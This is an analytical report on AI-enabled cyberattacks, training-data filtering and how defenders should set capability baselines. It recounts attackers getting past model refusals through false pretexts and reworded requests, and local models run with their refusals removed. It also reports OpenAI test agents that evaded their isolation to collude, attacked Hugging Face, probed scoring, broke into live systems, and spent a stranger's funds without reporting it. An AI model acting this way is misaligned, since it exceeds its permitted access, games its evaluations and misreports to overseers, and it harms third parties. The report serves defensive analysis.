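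Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison possible by training protein models both with and without viral proteins. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. On one test, increasing model size improved filtered models only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning then restored almost all the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

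These exclusions are weak because the missing data is public. Deep Ignorance offers more protection if an attacker needs experts to assemble the training text. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but does not block it. It also warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, so lacking machine-learning expertise may become less of an obstacle.

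### Kimi K3.1 Pro without cyberattack material

Moonshot applied filtering to a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security content in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

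It also tested a version trained without these cuts. Each model had three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel, into an exploit that could run any code on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
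| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyber material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the published model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points, or a sixth, of the 57-point improvement it could have released.

Percentages close to 100 can hide differences in ability, so this comparison uses the odds of success, as on CAISI's 400-point scale. The full improvement over Kimi K3 is about 512 points, and removing the cyber material reduced it by 140 points, or 27%. On either measure, most of the gain in hacking skill came from the rest of the training.

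The model scored 81% on a test that gave it the program's source code and a hint about the flaw, so the score doesn't mean it could break into 81% of real systems. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when CAISI and AISI tested it on browser flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing. Moonshot's tasks were therefore probably much easier than the ones CAISI and AISI used.

The result also doesn't show how well filtering would work from the start of pre-training, as in Deep Ignorance. Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3, so the cuts could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. A developer that also filtered the original data might achieve a larger reduction.

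Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This reference point moves, as does the one OpenAI used when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. If Moonshot always stayed three months behind, the models available to attackers would improve as quickly as closed models do, with a three-month delay.

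The company may soon also have a legal reason to make such cuts. AsiaOne reports that China proposed export controls in October that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities. If the rules cover published weights, other Chinese developers may also weaken their models' hacking skills before release.

### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge from general tendencies. A scientific fact may appear in only a small share of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. A tendency such as writing toxic text doesn't depend on particular facts, and filtering has been less successful at preventing it. They cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained with it.

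Hacking also depends on precise facts, such as how a particular kind of memory error works. But much of building an exploit is reading code, forming a theory about why a program fails, running it, and trying again. Programmers do the same when they fix bugs, which helps explain how Claude Mythos Preview learned to hack without security training. To keep a model from learning these skills, a developer would have to remove much of the ordinary programming from its training data, and few customers would want the resulting model. Moonshot is unlikely to give up the coding ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5.

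Missing facts are also easier to replace in hacking than in biology. An attacker can give the model the target's source code, its documentation or a published fix, as Epoch AI did in its Firefox tests. The model can then test an exploit within seconds. Someone planning a biological attack can also supply papers, but checking the model's advice takes materials, equipment and time in a laboratory.

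However, biology requires reasoning as well as facts, and a model can learn the reasoning needed to plan an experiment or find the error in a protocol from harmless science. That may be why filtering seemed to reduce gpt-oss's biological ability only a little. OpenAI's filter may have been less strict than the one in Deep Ignorance, but the gpt-oss result is a reason for caution about applying findings from a 6.9-billion-parameter model to much larger ones.

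### Effect on the offensive baseline

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, so the best open-weight model in general ability was not the best at hacking. The lag in general ability was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, but the lag in cyber security was at least three months, according to Moonshot.

An open-weight baseline therefore needs a separate calculation for each domain d, such as biology or cyber security:

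B_d = max over m of S_d(m, f)

Here m ranges over all downloadable open-weight models, including old ones. S_d is a model's score in that domain, and f is the best fine-tuning the attacker can afford.

Attackers can choose their model, so the baseline depends on the highest open-weight score. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had the highest in Moonshot's comparison, 90.5%. The highest is now DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 85.7%. The cuts therefore lowered Kimi's score by 9.5 points but the baseline by only 4.8. If DeepSeek had published a model that scored 95%, the cuts would not have lowered the baseline at all.

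Fine-tuning could shrink even that reduction. The 90.5% version gives a rough idea of what an attacker might get from Kimi K3.1 Pro by restoring the missing training. The cost of that is unknown, and further training added far more hacking skill to GLM-5.2 than to gpt-oss. A criminal group without its own training staff would probably have to use the published model as it is, so 81% is the better estimate for such a group. For a government agency, an analyst should assume something closer to 90.5%.

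In biology, filtering could make a larger difference to what individuals can do. Suppose a closed model reaches some level of capability in January, and a filtered open-weight model released in July falls well short of it. A well-funded group spends a month and $50,000 on data and fine-tuning and reaches that level in August, a lag of seven months. A person without that money or expertise has to wait until someone publishes the fine-tuned weights or another developer releases an unfiltered model that reaches the same level.

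## Which models appear in recorded attacks

In threat reports, most of the detailed cases from 2025 and 2026 involve hosted closed models. But the reports are a poor guide to how often attackers use closed and open-weight models, because companies can see misuse of the models they host, while a downloaded model normally leaves records only on the attacker's own machines.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

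In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, describes the group's link to China only as likely.

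Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to breaking in and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. The group mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools and needed few advanced exploits. The campaign therefore didn't require skill at building new exploits, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview seven months later.

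The operators got past Claude's refusals by lying about who they were and why they wanted the work done. This bought them enough time to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and told victims and the authorities. The bans did not necessarily end the group's access to the victims, because it had apparently already passed some of that access to other teams.

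Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see only the group's use of Claude. The group may have used other models. Anthropic didn't say which version of Claude was involved, so an analyst can't look up how that version scored on tests.

### Later misuse of hosted models

Other attackers soon worked in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. They include a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and thefts of customer data by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters.

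All the cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models and points to their safeguards as a reason. Another likely reason is that access to these models was restricted. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse.

At least one group wanted a stronger model than it could get. The Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it never got access.

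Attackers also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a hosted model. The customer then pays for the attacker's use of the model, and the attack looks like the customer's own activity. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over other people's exposed models.

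Some of the evidence that attackers misuse hosted models comes from outside the AI companies. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes records of prompts that Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected from attackers' own computers. The attackers were using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor or Google's Gemini. This confirms that attackers use hosted models, but the study covered only cloud-based AI, so it can't show how many others use downloaded models.

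### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own models, not a malicious user. OpenAI was testing how well they could build exploits and had switched off their guardrails, as Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model.

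METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each on its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

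In Willison's early account, the model was trying to steal the test answers. METR later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. METR warns that the agents doing the analysis were often unreliable and that a small part of the activity was missing from its data.

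This attack came from the developer's own test and involved neither a criminal nor a public release. Withholding a model and banning suspicious customers protect against outsiders, but not against an attack like this one. It matters for an offensive baseline because a defender who planned only for downloadable models would have overlooked it. The incident doesn't show that criminals could do the same, since they would need access to the models without guardrails and enough computing power to run hundreds of agents.

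OpenAI has had other such incidents. In *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI models that were asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took non-public records. Another model, which had no funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and didn't mention this in its report.

### Open-weight models in criminal and state attacks

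Documented attacks with open-weight models are fewer, and the evidence is often incomplete. The clearest case of an attacker running such models privately is BOSSAI, a system of 12 AI agents that one person in Taiwan used against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. According to *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, the operator stole medical and personal data from universities and emergency services providers.

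The operator first tried commercial models, including Chinese ones with open weights. They helped build the system but refused requests to find or exploit vulnerabilities. The operator then ran models locally with their refusals removed. These were less effective, were short of computing power, and made many mistakes. The case shows that a person working alone can do real harm with local models, but that removing refusals doesn't give that person the performance testers get from a leading open-weight model on good hardware.

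A state-linked group may have solved the hardware problem by using its victims' computers. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) summarises a September report in which Google said it suspected UNC6508, a China-linked group, of running an open-weight model inside cloud systems the group had broken into. This would have hidden the group's use of AI from the model companies. Gizmodo reports that the group had targeted American academic, medical and military research institutions.

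TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, obtained scripts and logs showing Chinese state-linked groups using DeepSeek models throughout their operations, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, though other changes may have contributed. TeamT5 says the hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly powerful and has weak safeguards.

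TeamT5 had recorded no attack with the stronger Kimi K3 and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. If so, a baseline based on the best open-weight model would overstate the capability of the models these groups use. But the article appeared in August, within weeks of Kimi K3's release, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that these groups don't use it.

Attackers can use an open-weight model through its developer's service instead of downloading it. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker whose main AI agent ran on DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek could therefore have monitored the activity or closed the account. In the recovered records, all the agent's attempts to break in on its own failed. The attacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

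Reports can also lead analysts to confuse open-source agent software with open-weight models. In July 2026, attackers used two open-source agent programs against Taiwanese government systems. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the attackers compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in four days. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack. Tenable names only the agent programs, which don't establish which model the attackers used. The suspected link to China rests on one security firm's analysis.

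Criminals have also shown interest in newer open-weight models. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past the model's refusals. Forum posts like these don't show that anyone has used the model successfully. The consultant also said that much of the AI-made malware found in real attacks was poor.

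### Why hosted models are easier to see

A company that hosts a model can link an attacker's requests to an account, look for patterns over several weeks and compare them with other cases. Nobody can do this for a model that runs on private hardware, so outsiders usually learn which local model an attacker used only if they obtain the attacker's files.

| Attack | Model and where it ran | How outsiders learned about the model |
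|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude, on Anthropic's service | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model, at OpenAI | OpenAI identified its own models |
| Unit 42's case, 2026 | DeepSeek, on DeepSeek's service | The attacker's agent exposed its files by accident |
| BOSSAI, 2026 | Models without refusals, run locally | Acronis examined the attacker's system |

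Hugging Face's experience shows that a victim may be unable to tell from an attack which model was used. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. If a criminal had been running a downloaded model, no company could have come forward to identify it.

A simple formula shows how much this difference can distort the record:

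recorded ratio = true ratio × (h / l)

The true ratio of attacks using hosted models to attacks using local ones can't be worked out from published cases, because nobody knows how likely each kind is to come to light with its model identified. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks of each kind, and investigators identify the model in 20 of the hosted cases and two of the local ones. The record would then contain ten hosted attacks for every local one, although attackers used both equally.

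The local cases that become public probably also overrepresent careless attackers, because careful ones are less likely to expose their files. BOSSAI's poor results may therefore understate what a skilled group gets from a local model.

Reporting habits also bias the record. Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of misuse, which makes Claude prominent whether or not attackers prefer it. TeamT5 mainly describes Chinese groups, many of whose targets are in Taiwan. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that groups aligned with Russia and North Korea have used commercial AI, so DeepSeek's popularity with Chinese hackers may not extend to other countries.

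### Cost, convenience and the risk of detection

The record is better evidence of what attackers can do than of what they prefer. It shows that some attackers use hosted models despite trained refusals and monitoring, and that some run open-weight models privately. It also includes some reasons for their choices.

Hosted models are more convenient for attackers, who need no servers and can use a stronger model than most people could run themselves. Open-weight models would normally be cheaper, but the largest ones need expensive hardware, and an attacker with a stolen API key can use a closed model for free. A hosted closed model may therefore be both better and cheaper for a person working alone.

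Refusals push some attackers toward open-weight models. They drove the BOSSAI operator to local models. OpenAI's systems refused requests from an account that OpenAI links to the attacker Unit 42 described, and OpenAI later disabled the account. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. But models don't always refuse. TeamT5 found a group that had persuaded Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

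Lawfare describes another attacker who met little resistance from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that a locally run Qwen 3.6 could now do the same work. The claim about Qwen is a prediction. It is plausible for routine hacking, but BOSSAI suggests that a poorly equipped attacker could find the work harder than Lawfare expects.

The risk of detection should matter most to spies, who often want to stay inside a network for months and can afford their own servers. UNC6508 fits this pattern. But the groups behind the 2025 campaign and the Russian operation used Claude, even though Anthropic could watch them. They may have expected to finish before Anthropic acted, or to open new accounts after a ban.

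These choices could change as downloadable models improve. A group that accepted Anthropic's monitoring in 2025 because no model it could run privately was good enough would have less reason to accept it now. Most of the attacks described here took place before 25 August 2026, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so they can't show whether attackers have since moved to models of that strength.

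## The arguments for each baseline, with a worked comparison

Some attackers use hosted closed models and others run open-weight models privately, so the record of attacks can't show which baseline is right. The arguments for each depend on who can use which model, how soon they can use it, and what the target is. In December 2026, switching from the closed to the open-weight baseline changes the verdict for a well-secured company network, but not for a browser whose users are waiting for a fix.

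### The case for the closed frontier

The strongest closed model gives defenders early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. AISI's 1 December results show how abruptly capabilities can change. AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, according to Constantin, and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
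|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, which is very high for a network with no planted weakness.

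Other tests also show a large jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's own challenges, which use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite".

Zero Energy is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. The configuration error put the models roughly where an attacker with a foothold would be, although they had no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Its security controls were all automated, so the test can't show whether Astra would have stayed hidden from a security team.

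Early warning is a good reason to follow closed models, but their scores don't show what attackers can do today. AISI tested Astra with its cyber safeguards off. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk security help and reserves a version with fewer cyber refusals for approved security users, whom it monitors. OpenAI had planned similar limits for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

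Supporters of the closed baseline answer that such safeguards fail. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively and got the help.

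Those models date from late 2025, and developers have since strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities) for that model. Anthropic still thought someone would probably find one eventually. Until then, an attacker who gets round some of the safeguards may get much less from a closed model than its score with safeguards off suggests. The most useful figure would be a score with safeguards on, after a determined effort to defeat them, but AISI's Zero Energy results don't include one.

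A government may not need to defeat any safeguards, because it could build an equally good model or steal the weights. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal leading models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thinks China may already have very good models that it has not made public, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

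Outsiders can't check that suspicion. In June, David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, estimated that America led China by six to nine months. AISI found open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones, so if Sacks's estimate applies to cyber skills and to China's private models, Chinese state hackers would have little advantage over anyone with a downloaded model. State capability is therefore a reason to use the closed baseline mainly for organisations that foreign governments are likely to target, because relying on such estimates is too risky for them.

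Closed models can also cause harm without any malicious user, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and keeping the weights private does nothing to prevent this. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on.

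In most of the summer's cases, though, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. GLM-5.3 could probably do that too. A defender who had fixed these weaknesses with only open-weight models in mind would probably have stopped most of the closed models as well.

### The case for the best open-weight model

Developers of hosted models keep logs, which can later reveal an attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe argues that this risk helped keep attackers from making full use of AI agents until June 2026, when GLM-5.2 allowed them to run long tasks without being monitored. Saxe says the model can run on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, and expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

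The hardware can now be much cheaper. jyn estimates that a machine that can run the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash costs $5,000 to $15,000. jyn had no exploit-building scores for the smaller model and assumed it would score about the same as GLM-5.3 or slightly lower.

Saxe wrote soon after GLM-5.2's release and cited users who found it as good as GPT-5.5 or nearly as good. In later government tests, GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.6 on short tasks but stalled on a long attack. Saxe probably also overestimates how much the logs deterred attackers, since even state-linked groups used Claude while Anthropic could watch them.

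Newer evidence fits Saxe's forecast better. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said AI was making attacks faster and cheaper, largely because attackers can combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with hosted models from illegal resellers. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, so the timing suggests that the release may have contributed to the rise. But the hacking software could have caused a rise by itself, and the resellers show that hosted models contributed too.

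Uren argues that open-weight models have made the debate over access to Mythos moot. The hacker who attacked 14 companies gave vague instructions and seemed to have little skill, but the models supplied most of what was missing. Uren thinks routine hacking no longer needs the best models and that governments should improve security instead of trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors. The NCSC reports that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new and that established good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which supports Uren's point about routine hacking.

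"Moot" is too strong for better-defended targets. Uren accepts that attackers can't simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign by itself, whereas Astra got through Zero Energy without human help. An organisation that has already fixed its routine weaknesses needs to know about that difference. The open-weight baseline also goes out of date quickly. A company that spends five months preparing for GLM-5.3 will probably face a better downloadable model by the time it finishes.

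### Why access widens while leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how AI capabilities spread:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and p is the performance of the finished model. The function f_h gives the number of operations the money buys, which depends on hardware prices. The function f_a gives the performance those operations produce, which depends on the algorithms. Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, with two effects:

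- **Access effect.** Reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
- **Performance effect.** The same spending buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders also advance.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months and that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, those rates halve the cost every six and a half months. If language models improved at the same pace, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $8 million two years later.

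The developers that spend the most therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first. Others reach it later for less money, but by then the leaders have advanced further. Publishing weights speeds up the spread, because one developer pays for the training and everyone else can use the model without training their own. The open-weight baseline tracks the access effect and the closed baseline tracks the performance effect, which is why the lag can stay the same while the score gap grows.

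Leaders can use their advantage for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. Even with a very capable protein model, defenders may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. A long lag may therefore protect people less in biology than in cyber security.

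In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch the few largest training projects, but one that wants to stop novices from hacking a power grid has to restrict access to a fixed level of capability, which becomes cheaper and more widely available every year. Toner argues that restricting it indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls and still fail.

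Toner proposes strengthening defences during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period before a capability spreads. This buffer corresponds to preparation time, but some of the work it allows, such as planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, needs no AI. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Even a defender who fears only downloadable models has a reason to test closed ones, because testing them helps with forecasting.

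Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend also reducing the harm expected from a given level of spread.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. Something close to this happened when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through post-training alone.

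### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

A US government order in June 2026 gives some evidence of what controls on closed models alone can achieve. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

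Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the government did not publish the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that all eight other models it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the order lifted.

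Four days after the order, while American companies couldn't use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could download. One security researcher told Axios that restricting the best American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate new attacks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days.

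If Anthropic's tests are right, the order could not have kept the abilities described in Amazon's report from foreign attackers, because an open-weight model already had them. It had a better chance of keeping Mythos 5's skill at building exploits from them, since GLM-5.2 was far from matching it. But Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, so the order's immediate effect was to take the model away from defenders. Nineteen days is too short to show whether a lasting restriction would have delayed attackers.

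### Lag, access delay and hardening time

Whether defenders have enough time depends on three periods, measured here in months. L is the lag before an open-weight model matches a closed one. The access delay a is the time before defenders get the closed capability, counted from the same day as L. H is the time they then need to harden their systems. The margin is

margin = L − a − H

If it is positive, defenders finish before attackers can download an equally capable model. If it is negative, they finish too late.

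| Defender | L | a | H | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five months to harden, short lag | 4 | 1 | 5 | −2 |
| Five months to harden, long lag | 7 | 1 | 5 | +1 |
| One week to harden, short lag | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | +2.75 |
| One year to harden, long lag | 7 | 1 | 12 | −6 |

For GPT-6 Astra, the lag can be counted from 1 September 2026, when OpenAI was preparing its release. A defender who got access on 1 October and needed five months would finish on 1 March 2027. If open-weight models took four months to match Astra, attackers could download an equal model on 1 January, two months before the defender finished. If they took seven months, attackers would have to wait until 1 April, a month after the defender finished.

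AISI's range for GLM-5.2 is four to seven months, so this defender can't tell from AISI's results whether it will finish in time. The estimates for GLM-5.3 are less favourable. CAISI's four months gives a margin of −2 months, and Barry's estimate of about four and a half to five and a half months at the date of release gives −1.5 to −0.5. But jyn expected a GLM model at Astra's level in about a year, which would give a margin of +6.

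The precise lag matters only to defenders who need three to six months to harden their systems. With an access delay of one month and a lag of four to seven, defenders who need less than three months will finish in time and those who need more than six will finish late, wherever the lag falls in that range.

The five months for H are an assumption, and the real figure varies widely. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that some technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month. But jyn points out that critical systems often need an in-person visit or a carefully staged update to avoid downtime.

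Defenders can improve their margin by starting before they have the closed model. If two of the five months are spent on work that doesn't require the model, such as listing old systems and testing backups, they can start that work during the access delay. The total time then falls from six months to five, and the margins in the first two rows improve to −1 and +2. If a restriction like the June order added 19 days of waiting, a margin of +1 would fall to about +0.4, unless the restriction also slowed the developers of open-weight models.

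The closed baseline treats attackers as if they had the capability from the first day, so L is zero. The margin in the example is then −6, and it can never be positive, however fast defenders work. This is realistic for an attacker who steals the weights or has an equal model, but it ignores the whole preparation time when an attacker has to wait for a downloadable model.

A positive margin covers only one level of capability. About five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and OpenAI's preparations to release GPT-6 Astra. A defender with an access delay of one month and a hardening time of five months would still have been hardening against Mythos Preview when GPT-6 Astra arrived.

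### The two columns in December 2026

Putting the two baselines side by side shows where the choice changes the verdict on defence:

| | Closed: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Open-weight: GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the full ability | OpenAI and testers; approved users get a less restricted version | Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware |
| Zero Energy | Solved in all 23 completed runs | No published result |
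| Irregular's attack scenarios solved at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 | 3 of 13 |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra: 100%, according to jyn | 54.4%, according to Z.ai |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GPT-6 Astra: 171 | 160 |
| Verdict: Firefox before a published fix reaches users | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| Verdict: small, weakly defended network | Defence fails | Defence probably fails after repeated attempts |
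| Verdict: hardened network that nobody is watching | Defence fails | Defence probably holds against a model working alone |

For Firefox, the open-weight result is the more direct evidence, since GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases in Epoch AI's test. Astra has no published result on the same task, but it is so much better at building exploits that failure would be surprising.

The verdict on the weakly defended network relies on Kimi K3, another open-weight model, which completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. An attacker can keep trying if nobody notices, and if each attempt has a 10% chance, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

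The verdict changes for the hardened network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GLM-5.3 would probably fail too, since it solved fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks. A skilled person guiding GLM-5.3, or better tools around it, could change that.

Neither column covers a hardened network with an active security team, because AISI's test didn't include one. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, current AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may be designed to be stealthier. A good security team would therefore probably improve the result in the open-weight column. How much it would help against Astra is unknown.

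### Reporting both columns

An analyst can publish both columns instead of choosing one, preferably with a clear purpose for each. The open-weight column shows which defences need to be in place now against any attacker. The closed column shows what defenders should prepare for over the next few months, and what likely targets of foreign governments should already assume.

Attackers differ, so a single column can mislead even if its score is accurate. Suppose one attacker in 50 can use Astra without safeguards and breaks into a certain network 90% of the time, while the other 49 use GLM-5.3 and succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate is

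0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.7%

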